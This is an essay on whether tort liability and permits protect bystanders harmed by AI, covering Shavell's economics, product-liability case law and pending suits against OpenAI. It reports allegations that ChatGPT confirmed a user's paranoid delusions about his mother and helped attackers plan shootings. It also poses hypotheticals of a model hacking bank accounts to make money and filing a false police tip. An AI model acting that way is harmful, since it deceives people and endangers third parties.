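# Do liability and certification protect people who are not an AI system's customers?

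## How lawsuits and licences are supposed to protect bystanders

Liability and certification are two legal ways of getting companies to prevent harm. Liability applies after someone has been harmed. That person can sue, and the company responsible may have to pay. Certification mostly comes beforehand, when a regulator or private body examines a system or company and formally finds that it meets a standard. For some activities, such as running driverless cars on public roads, a company may also need an operating permit, which the authorities can suspend or withdraw.

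AI systems affect many people besides those who pay for them. A delivery robot shares the pavement with pedestrians. Software that ranks job applications works for the employer, not for the applicant, and the person in a faked photograph may never have heard of the program that produced it. When such people come to harm they are bystanders: they neither bought the AI system nor chose to use it. The companies involved are developers, which build AI models and systems, and deployers, which put them to work. (A deployer can also be an individual, and one company can be both developer and deployer.)

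A company has a commercial reason to keep its customers safe, but much less reason to protect bystanders. A common argument is that the law can make up for this. If injured bystanders can sue, and the company can lose its permit after a bad accident, then even a company that cares only about money will take care not to harm them.

### Customers can walk away

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) of how a customer's safety affects a company's finances. A product costs 10 to make. If the maker takes no precautions, each unit has a 9% chance of causing an accident that does 100 in damage, an average loss of 9. Precautions costing 2 would cut the chance to 3% and the average loss to 3.

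Suppose first that the accidents harm the customer, as when a water heater bursts in the buyer's house, and that nobody can sue. The careless maker charges 10, and a customer who knows the risk adds the expected damage of 9 to get what Shavell calls the full price, 19. The careful maker charges 12, but its expected damage is only 3, so its full price is 15. Customers therefore buy from the careful maker, and the careless one goes out of business even without lawsuits.

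Some accidents harm strangers instead, as when a petrol tanker explodes beside someone's home. The customer then doesn't bear the damage and compares only the prices, 10 and 12. Unless the victims can make the company pay, the careful maker loses its customers, so the same competition that protected the buyer of the water heater puts the neighbours at risk.

This account slightly overstates how well the market protects customers, because it assumes they know how risky each seller is. Shavell gives restaurants as a counterexample in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Diners may know how common food poisoning is in general, but if they can't tell which kitchens are clean, no restaurant can charge more for being clean, so none has a reason to bother. Customers therefore sometimes need the law too, but those who know they can't judge the risk can at least insist on a guarantee before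 they pay. A pedestrian has no such chance to bargain with the owner of a delivery robot.

### Would customers pay to protect strangers?

Bystanders might be safe anyway if customers cared enough about them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about an extreme case, in which a driverless car could either run over pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 respondents recruited through the Mechanical Turk marketplace and paid 25 cents.

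In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but in the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

Respondents were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In the third survey, they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians died, and 19 for a car that minimised casualties and would therefore sacrifice the respondent and a family member. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 as something to buy.

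Respondents did not want the government to decide for them either. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 for an unregulated car to 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule might put so many people off driverless cars that the delay in adopting them would cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

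The respondents, who may not have represented the country, were answering hypothetical questions about a product that was not yet on sale. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion might change. There is also some disagreement about how selfish the answers were. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which re-examines the same surveys, notes that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the casualty-minimising car, and most cars carry only one person.

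The bigger problem is that the dilemma is much harsher than most decisions about bystander safety. Someone who won't die for ten strangers might happily pay a little more for delivery by a robot that brakes earlier. The surveys do show that people can sincerely approve of a safety feature and want it in everyone else's car but not buy it themselves, and a company that goes by its sales will see only that they didn't buy it.

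### What tort law and permits add

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. Tort law matters to bystanders because it applies even when the two sides have had no earlier dealings. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A contract can sometimes limit this duty but does not create it, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

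In one hypothetical case, a user tells an AI model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The account owners have no contract with the developer, but they may have a claim against it if the developer should have foreseen that the model might misbehave in this way and failed to take reasonable precautions.

How much the victim has to show depends on the rule that the court applies:

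- Under **negligence**, a company pays for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This is the usual rule for accidents between strangers.
- Under **strict liability**, the company pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Courts mostly keep this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals.

Product liability, the rules that hold manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, mixes elements of both, and the mix varies between American states.

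Certification and permits are forms of regulation that can help bystanders in two ways. The standard a company must meet may force it to take precautions before anyone gets hurt, and once the company is operating, the prospect of losing its permit gives it a reason to avoid accidents. Not every certificate does both. A company may lose little if a private body withdraws its seal of approval, whereas a robotaxi company can't operate without a permit.

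### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and safety rules

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard treatment of when to use liability and when to use regulation. He identifies four factors that determine the choice, and gives everyday examples of them in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

Someone who fells a tree in their back garden knows far more than any official about that tree and the neighbour's garage, and liability leaves the decision with that person. For many health and environmental dangers, a regulator who employs medical or ecological experts may know more about the risk.

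A collapsing dam or a hotel fire can cause more damage than the owner can pay for. The prospect of damages beyond that limit gives the owner no further reason to be careful, but a safety rule applies however much money the owner has.

Whoever causes a harm may escape a lawsuit. A patient with lung cancer may be unable to tell whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or nothing in particular. Other harms affect so many people so slightly that no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue.

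Liability can save on administrative costs because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while regulators must also check companies that would never have hurt anyone. But individual lawsuits are expensive. In *liability for accidents* (2008), an entry for an economics dictionary, Shavell cited estimates that legal and other administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

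AI developers generally understand their systems better than regulators do, which is a reason for liability. But some of the harms AI causes are hard to trace or could exceed a company's assets, which is a reason for regulation.

Shavell thought that a country could use both liability and regulation. In the companion paper's model, the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones. Liability can correct for the laxness, because a company that could do a lot of damage could also have to pay a lot in court, so it will take more care than the standard requires.

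Liability adds less to regulation when companies have fewer assets or are less likely to be sued, and it can add nothing even when the threat of a lawsuit is only somewhat weak. Shavell calculated an example in which the possible harm ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars, depending on the company. When companies had 80,000 dollars in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best policy was to require them to spend at least 70 dollars on care, and liability led most of them to spend more. When they had 60,000 dollars in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability no longer led any company to spend more than the minimum, and the best minimum rose to 86.12 dollars, the same as if nobody could sue.

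### The company's calculation

The same paper contains a formula for the cost that a company faces under liability. Shavell's version has no term for a permit. With one added, and with the letters changed slightly, the company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) · [q · min(D, A) + r · V]

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and q is the chance that the victim sues and wins. D is the damages, A is the assets that a claimant can reach, and min(D, A) is the smaller of the two, since nobody can collect more than the company has. In the last term, r is the chance of losing the permit after an accident, and V is the permit's value to the company. Leaving the permit aside, the company's expected liability is p(x) · q · min(D, A), the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount it pays.

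The formula assumes that the company knows its own risks, plans ahead, and is indifferent between a 1% chance of losing $10 million and a guaranteed loss of $100,000.

Suppose a company runs delivery robots, and each year there is a 1% chance that one of them will seriously injure a pedestrian, causing 10 million dollars of harm. The company can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending 40,000 dollars a year. We start with the most favourable case, in which the victim always sues and wins (q = 1), damages equal the harm, the company can pay in full, and no permit is at stake.

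| | No spending on care | 40,000 dollars spent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the injury | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected liability | 100,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| Company's total cost | 100,000 dollars | 90,000 dollars |
| Total cost if nobody could sue | 0 | 40,000 dollars |

The company spends 40,000 dollars on precautions to avoid 50,000 dollars of expected harm. A public-spirited official weighing the cost of the precautions against the harm to pedestrians would have made the same decision. The bottom row shows that if the pedestrian had no claim, the precautions would be a pure loss to the company.

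Spending 40,000 dollars on precautions that halve a 1% risk of an accident is worthwhile for the company only if each accident costs it at least 8 million dollars (40,000 divided by 0.005), or four fifths of the harm. If it expects to pay less than that, for whatever reason, it buys none of the precautions, because the choice in this example is all or nothing.

This calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if a court would regard the 40,000-dollar measures as reasonable care, a company that takes them pays 40,000 dollars and escapes liability, instead of facing an expected bill of 100,000. The company has a stronger incentive to take care than under strict liability, but pedestrians now bear the 50,000 dollars of expected harm that remains each year.

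The price of a delivery also leaves out that leftover harm, so people order too many deliveries. The same thing happens in Shavell's earlier example, where production costs 10, when the victims are strangers. The product sells for 12 under negligence and 15 under strict liability, so a customer who values it at 13 buys it under negligence, even though making and using it costs society 15.

Another weakness of negligence, which may matter for AI, is that a court can judge only the kinds of care it can observe and evaluate. Shavell usually illustrates this with how often a driver looks in the mirror, but in the dictionary entry he also mentioned research and development. A court may be able to establish that a developer skipped a standard safety test, but it would have a much harder time deciding that the developer should have spent another year looking for a safer design.

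### The case for relying on them

In its strongest form, the argument assumes very little goodwill. The prospect of a 10-million-dollar bill gives the robot company a reason to protect pedestrians even if neither it nor its customers care about them. A regulator doesn't have to know which sensor to fit or how fast a robot can safely turn a corner, because the company already knows or can find out more cheaply than anyone else.

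Tort law also covers dangers that no rule addresses. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this an important advantage in a field that changes faster than regulators can act, because a court can judge each accident on its facts. They add that litigation can frighten companies precisely because it is slow and costly.

Lawsuits and safety rules can also strengthen each other. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that ignores regulators is more exposed to liability. Complying with the rule does not usually protect a company from liability, so it still has a reason to do more than the rule requires. If some victims never sue, higher damages can make up for it. Shavell's dictionary entry divides the harm by the share of victims who sue, so if half of them sue, each should receive double their harm. A regulator can also withdraw a permit even if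 no victim goes to court.

This is a good argument, but van der Merwe and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from much of it. They give tort law a subsidiary role, and if they had to choose between tort law and regulation for the most capable AI systems, they would probably choose regulation.

Under this formula, the pedestrian needs a legal claim, proof of what caused the injury, a loss big enough to be worth suing over and a defendant with money. Without all of these, the pedestrian needs a regulator who is willing to revoke a permit that the company depends on.

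### Dean Ball's case for contracts

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks this discussion gives bystanders too much attention. In his view, AI safety advocates dwell on harm to third parties because it fits the worries they already had. Meanwhile, ordinary businesses and their insurers are trying to work out who pays when an AI product fails in a routine way, and most of those losses arise between companies that do business with each other. Ball would rather let those companies divide the risk by contract than leave it to judges and juries.

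His most ambitious proposal is for AI agents to negotiate the contracts. Each side's agent would assess the intended use, and the terms would vary with the danger. For example, the developer might promise generous cover to a florist but much more limited cover to a hospital. The contract could include an estimate of the chance of injuring outsiders and provide for their compensation. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies. In return, developers who took part would be immune from tort claims.

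Ball excludes catastrophes from this proposal and accepts that contracts may miss some other injuries to third parties, though he suspects these are relatively rare. Another of his proposals keeps a standard of reasonable care and adds a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability if it followed recognised best practices.

Contracts can provide part of this protection. If a restaurant leases the delivery robots, the lease can make the developer pay for injuries caused by faulty software and the restaurant pay for those caused by overloading. Each company then pays for the injuries it is best placed to prevent, and the lease can require both to set money aside for claims.

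Neither company has an obvious reason to offer the pedestrian anything, since both save money by leaving the pedestrian out. They have a compensation bill to divide only if the pedestrian can sue or if legislators require compensation as one of the minimum terms, and in the second case the pedestrian's protection comes from regulation. In the robot example, if there is a contract but the pedestrian cannot sue and the law does not require compensation, the company's expected liability stays at zero and it does not spend the 40,000 dollars. Critics have made a similar point to Ball, arguing that the bystander has agreed to nothing and that any terms a bystander would accept depend on what a court would award without a contract.

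Ball's other, more troublesome objection is that a body of research casts doubt on whether lawsuits make companies more careful at all. The robot calculation can't answer this because its formula assumes that companies respond to expected costs. In the 2002 paper, Shavell called the empirical work on how liability affects accidents "somewhat limited", and apart from one general survey, the studies he listed were about car accidents.

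## Whether an injured bystander has a legal claim

Lawsuits can make companies more careful only if someone is able to sue. In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a product that someone else had bought usually had no claim against its maker.

### From the mail coach to the oncoming car

Under the old rule, an injured person could sue the seller only if the two had a contract with each other, a requirement called privity. Its best-known source is an English case, Winterbottom v. Wright (1842), in which a mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. The court rejected the driver's claim against the contractor responsible for repairs because the contractor had promised the Postmaster General, not the driver, to maintain the coach. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, feared that otherwise every passenger and even any passer-by could sue when a coach overturned, and he seems to have thought the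 passer-by's claim too absurd to need an answer.

American courts adopted the rule but made exceptions for things like mislabelled poison. In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company (1916), New York's highest court widened the exceptions so far that little of the rule was left. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed and threw him out of the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. It argued that it owed MacPherson nothing because its contract was with the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that a manufacturer must make a product carefully, whatever the contracts say, if the product will endanger people when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it.

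The tort scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the MacPherson decision as opening the courts to the driver and "even a pedestrian injured by the vehicle". MacPherson was in his own car and Cardozo wrote about users, but later courts extended the duty to people nearby. By 1934 it covered those in the vicinity of a product's expected use, according to the Restatement, an unofficial summary of tort law that American judges often follow.

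MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. Mass production made that harder because outsiders could no longer see how a factory worked, as Sharkey explains. In the 1960s courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The 1965 edition of the Restatement endorsed strict liability towards a product's "user or consumer" but took no position on anyone else. The reason, according to its official commentary, was that consumers had pressed for the new rule and "there is not the same demand for the protection of casual strangers".

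California's Supreme Court gave strangers the same protection four years later, in Elmore v. American Motors (1969). Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler when, according to the plaintiffs, its drive shaft came loose. The car crossed the road and hit one carrying members of the Waters family, who had bought nothing from American Motors. The court held that they could rely on strict liability just as Elmore could. If anything, it added, bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker. (Shavell's example of the exploding petrol tanker supports the same conclusion on economic grounds.)

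Most American states now let bystanders bring product claims, and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers any injured natural person. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can therefore normally bring a claim, but it will succeed only if the robot counts as defective.

### Defective by whose standard?

A product can be defective because the manufacturer did not follow its own design, because the design is too dangerous, or because the manufacturer failed to warn of a hidden risk. Complaints about AI systems mostly concern design and warnings, since these systems usually run as their developers built them.

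Under the 1965 Restatement, a product was unreasonably dangerous if it was more dangerous than the ordinary consumer who buys it would expect. This **consumer-expectations test** works reasonably well for an exploding bottle of lemonade, because neither the buyer nor a bystander expects it to explode. It works badly when the buyer knows about the danger and someone else bears it. Suppose a restaurant leases delivery robots that it knows brake late, because it likes the low price. The robots are as dangerous as their customer expected, so on a literal reading of the test they aren't defective, and an injured pedestrian who didn't know about the danger would lose the case.

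Courts have sometimes read the consumer test literally, counting only a consumer's expectations even when the injured person was a bystander. In Horst v. Deere (2009), a Wisconsin father mowing in reverse on a riding mower ran over his two-year-old son, who lost both feet. The mower had a feature that stopped the blades in reverse, but the operator could override it. The family wanted the jury to consider what a bystander would expect of the mower. Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused to create a separate test for bystanders and upheld the verdict for the manufacturer. Two years later, the state's legislature replaced the consumer test in design-defect cases.

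The test had an even odder result after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. In Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), victims sued the company that they believed had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. They alleged that it had sold explosive-grade material as ordinary fertiliser and could have made the product harder to detonate. A federal appeals court, applying Oklahoma law, asked whether the fertiliser was more dangerous than its ordinary buyer, a farmer, would expect. Nobody had suggested that it was, so the product claim failed, even though the victims were not the fertiliser's buyers.

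Mark Geistfeld's *Situating Bystanders Within Strict Products Liability* (2023) examines the awkward place of bystanders in a body of law built around consumers. A buyer who declines a safety feature is often making a sensible choice about their own money and safety. A court that respects that choice when the buyer is hurt has no similar reason to respect it when a stranger is hurt.

Sharkey reports that most American courts now judge designs by some form of **risk-utility test**, in which the jury weighs a design's benefits against its dangers. Some courts also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. The risk-utility test avoids much of the problem because the jury can count danger to anyone, including people on the pavement. In the robot example, $40,000 of precautions would prevent $50,000 of expected injuries a year, so a robot without the precautions would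 fail the test even if every restaurant were satisfied with it.

Warnings remain a weak point under either test. The developer can warn the restaurant that its robots brake late, which may protect the restaurant's staff, but the warning doesn't protect a pedestrian unless the restaurant changes how it uses the robots.

There is also a preliminary dispute over whether software, and especially a chatbot's output, is a product. Courts have traditionally excluded services and many intangible things from product liability. Sharkey would drop that distinction and let claims proceed where a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over the suicide of a chatbot's user, a federal court in Florida allowed design and warning claims to go forward in 2025. According to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, the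 case settled before the court reached the merits of those claims.

### Ordinary negligence as the alternative

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, defends ordinary negligence, rather than product liability, as the main basis for suing developers of general-purpose models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan lists product liability's special focus on consumers among its distortions.

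The objection becomes clear when a developer has to choose between users' interests and other people's. A chatbot that refuses more questions about weapons may protect strangers but annoy hunters and crime novelists. Reporting a user's violent messages to the police may save someone's life but compromise the user's privacy, and perhaps make other users less willing to confide in the system. A test based on what customers expect is a poor fit for these choices because it starts from the users' interests. Under negligence, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care towards everyone it foreseeably put at risk, so the stranger's interests count from the start.

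Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because general-purpose models can bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm but collect only some of the benefit, which might discourage useful work. Under negligence, a court can consider the wider benefits when deciding what care was reasonable, but a bystander injured by a careful developer's model gets no compensation.

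Sharkey prefers product liability because it focuses on the product's defect rather than the developer's practices, which outsiders often can't see. That helps a pedestrian who has no access to the company's internal documents. But product liability is closer to negligence than it sounds. Sharkey herself describes the risk-utility test as "negligence-inflected", and plaintiffs can plead both. The choice between them matters most in states that still rely on the consumer-expectations test, and in cases where nobody has sold a product.

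### Lost money and distress

Both routes work best for people who suffer bodily injury or property damage. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate a stranger who has lost only money. After a gas storage well at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles leaked for about four months from October 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover lost income through a negligence claim, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The judges feared they would have no sensible way to limit who could claim, since the businesses' suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers had also lost money.

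This rule covers much of the harm AI systems do to bystanders. In van der Merwe and colleagues' example, an AI model steals money from account holders, who lose nothing physical. A job applicant rejected by faulty software has no physical loss either, and may need to rely on discrimination law instead.

Claims for emotional distress are difficult for a similar reason. In Thing v. La Chusa (1989), a mother arrived to find her son lying injured in the road after a car hit him. California's Supreme Court rejected her claim for emotional harm because she had not been present at the accident. Someone shown in a faked sexual photograph may have a claim under privacy or defamation law, or under a statute written for the purpose, but such claims tend to apply more clearly to the person who made the picture than to the software's developer.

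Ramakrishnan proposes a limited extension of liability, in which courts would recognise a duty to prevent financial or emotional injury when a model's behaviour is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. This would cover a model that defrauds someone, but presumably not one that gives a shopkeeper's rival better business advice. The law already treats fraud differently from ordinary competition, so the proposal would answer the worry about where liability should stop. But judges would have to adopt it, so a bystander suing today can't count on it.

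### Tests and internal use

Product liability also requires a product that someone has sold or otherwise distributed. Developers use their own models inside the company for months before releasing them, to test them and to get work done, and those models can now act on the internet. Someone harmed by a model during this period has a problem that neither the Waters family nor MacPherson had, because no one has sold the model. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities that product liability may not cover, along with storing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and giving selected partners private access.

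Suppose a developer gives a model internet access during a test, and the model sends the police a false tip that names a real man. Officers then search his home. A product claim would be doubtful because the developer was running this copy for its own purposes, even if it sells the same model to customers. Negligence doesn't require a sale, so the man could argue that a developer giving a model access to live websites should foresee this kind of harm and take precautions. The limits on financial and emotional claims would then be an obstacle, since a search may humiliate him and cost him money without physically injuring him. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty might help, because a person who files a false police report may be committing a crime.

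He would also have to find out what had happened. The developer may be the only one able to trace the tip to its model, and Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose their systems' risks. This is one of his main reasons for thinking tort law isn't enough without regulation.

### When a user commits the crime

In the most serious cases so far, a chatbot user has killed or injured someone else. The company being sued can point out that the user chose to commit the crime.

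Gaines-Tabb shows how strong that defence can be. The victims brought a negligence claim as well as a product claim, and the appeals court rejected the negligence claim because the bombers' crime broke the chain of responsibility between the manufacturer and the deaths. Under the Restatement, however, a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that very crime made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a person who hands a gun to someone who has just threatened a neighbour can still be liable if that person shoots the neighbour.

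Sharkey draws a more optimistic lesson from Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries (2019). Manufacturers had sold turbines and other equipment without asbestos, and other companies' asbestos parts were added later. The US Supreme Court held that the equipment makers could still have a duty to warn. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might likewise have to warn or build in safeguards once it learns that users are adapting the program to produce sexual deepfakes of children. The comparison is limited because the court was applying maritime law to equipment that needed the added parts to work as intended, whereas a chatbot can work as intended without its user committing murder.

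Whether an injured bystander has a claim depends largely on what the company allegedly did wrong. If the chatbot's replies pushed the user towards violence, the victim can argue that the company created or increased the danger, and ordinary duties of care apply. If the company only learned of a threat and told no one, the victim needs another basis for a duty, because American law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers or to control other people.

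There are exceptions for certain relationships, the most famous of which comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users. It doesn't provide treatment, and it has hundreds of millions of users. But it holds a written record of what each user said, whereas the manufacturer in Gaines-Tabb didn't know who was buying its fertiliser or why.

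A related claim is **negligent entrustment**, which means supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier has reason to think will misuse it. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a San Francisco complaint, combines this claim with ordinary negligence and strict product liability. The plaintiff says she is in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and would use it again to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day. As Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. An order like this can protect a bystander before any injury, but only if she knows about the danger, and the victims in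 the following cases apparently did not.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at the home they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. That December First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in a California state court.

The bank alleges that ChatGPT spent months confirming Soelberg's paranoid beliefs. According to the complaint, as Courthouse News described it in *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, the chatbot listed more than ten supposed attempts on his life. It also allegedly described a blinking printer in Adams's office as a surveillance device that she was knowingly using against him. The bank says that OpenAI programmed the system to stop challenging users' false premises and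 to keep conversations going when they became dangerous. It also says that Altman overrode the safety team's objections to bring forward the release of GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used.

These claims are about design and warnings, so the bank doesn't have to show that OpenAI knew about Soelberg in particular, but it must show that the company owed a duty to the people around its users. In its first public response, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and described its work on recognising distress, but didn't set out a legal defence.

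Lawyers for other plaintiffs then asked the court to coordinate eight ChatGPT cases, which they described as involving "consumers injured or killed" through using the product. OpenAI supported the request and the bank opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination, included the bank's case, and put all the cases on hold until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Nobody could continue a challenge to the legal basis of the claims during the hold, so the order left open whether OpenAI owed Adams anything.

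A federal judge has come closer to that question in a separate suit filed by the estate of her son, Soelberg. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because the state case covered the same ground, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a model's tendency to encourage violence against others isn't necessarily the same issue as its tendency to encourage self-harm. OpenAI's duty to warn would depend on what it knew about each risk, and its knowledge of the two might differ.

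Seeborg was deciding only whether the two cases overlapped too much, but the distinction could hurt the bank. Evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen suicides among vulnerable users wouldn't automatically prove that it should have foreseen the killing of a user's mother.

### The Florida State University shooting

Several people have sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One is a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Another is Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman the gunman injured (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). Her suit names OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

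In one of the Florida cases, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company that couldn't have known about a particular plan might still have known that its chatbot would help people plan attacks. OpenAI's argument doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge, but a court may want to, because not knowing about the plan is a good answer to a claim that the company should have called the police and a weaker answer to a claim that it should have built the system differently.

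OpenAI also relies on the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. If a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, a court can't simply treat them as a defective product. The widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The same defence had little success in Garcia. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) Conway ruled at an early stage, and the case settled before any higher court reviewed the point. No decision on OpenAI's motion in the Florida shooting litigation had been reported by early December 2026.

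### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge cases come closest to Tarasoff, because the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's staff had identified the danger. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school. Another 27 people were injured, and Van Rootselaar died of an apparently self-inflicted wound.

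The plaintiffs allege that about eight months earlier an automated system at OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They say a safety team reviewed the account and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled the team and deactivated the account instead (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). Van Rootselaar then opened another one. OpenAI has acknowledged the ban and the second account, and Altman has publicly apologised for not reporting the first to the police.

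The plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision, and that the company put its reputation ahead of people's lives. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that Lehane had any part in the original decision and rejected the claim that those responsible don't prioritise safety.

Families and victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed seven cases against OpenAI in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers, students and a principal who were at the school, followed at the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. By then OpenAI faced more than 50 suits that Dupré (2026) grouped under consumer harm in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. So more than half of those suits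 involved people hurt by someone else who had used the product.

The plaintiffs' central claim is negligence, on the grounds that OpenAI knew enough about a specific user to have a duty to alert the police. If the allegations are true, the company will find it harder to plead ignorance here than in Florida. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that knowing about the threat created a duty to report it, and that a report would have made a difference eight months later.

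Under this theory, a company becomes liable because its staff noticed a threat, so it can reduce its exposure by employing fewer people to notice threats. Ramakrishnan's warning about disclosure applies here too. A court could partly avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable company would have detected, not just what this one did, but it would then have to decide how closely a company should read its users' conversations.

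OpenAI has mainly argued in court that the plaintiffs are suing in the wrong country. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental-health services and gun laws, and because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs chose California, where OpenAI is headquartered and where its leaders allegedly made the decision.

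Where the case is heard could affect the damages OpenAI would owe if it lost, as well as the convenience of the witnesses. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and inflation has since raised the cap to more than 400,000 Canadian dollars. British Columbia's wrongful-death law has long limited families to recovering their financial losses, which are usually small when the victim is a child. California doesn't cap damages for pain and suffering in ordinary negligence cases. A Canadian court could therefore be a way for OpenAI to lower D, the damages it expects to pay in the company's formula, without winning the argument about duty.

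The province doesn't want the cases moved. Its premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September British Columbia filed its own suit in the California federal court. Like the other lawsuits, it mainly alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Filing there undercuts OpenAI's appeal to the province's interests. But to the extent that the province wants to recover what it spent on emergency and other public services, it may be in a weaker position than the injured students, because American courts often refuse to make a wrongdoer repay such costs unless a statute provides for it.

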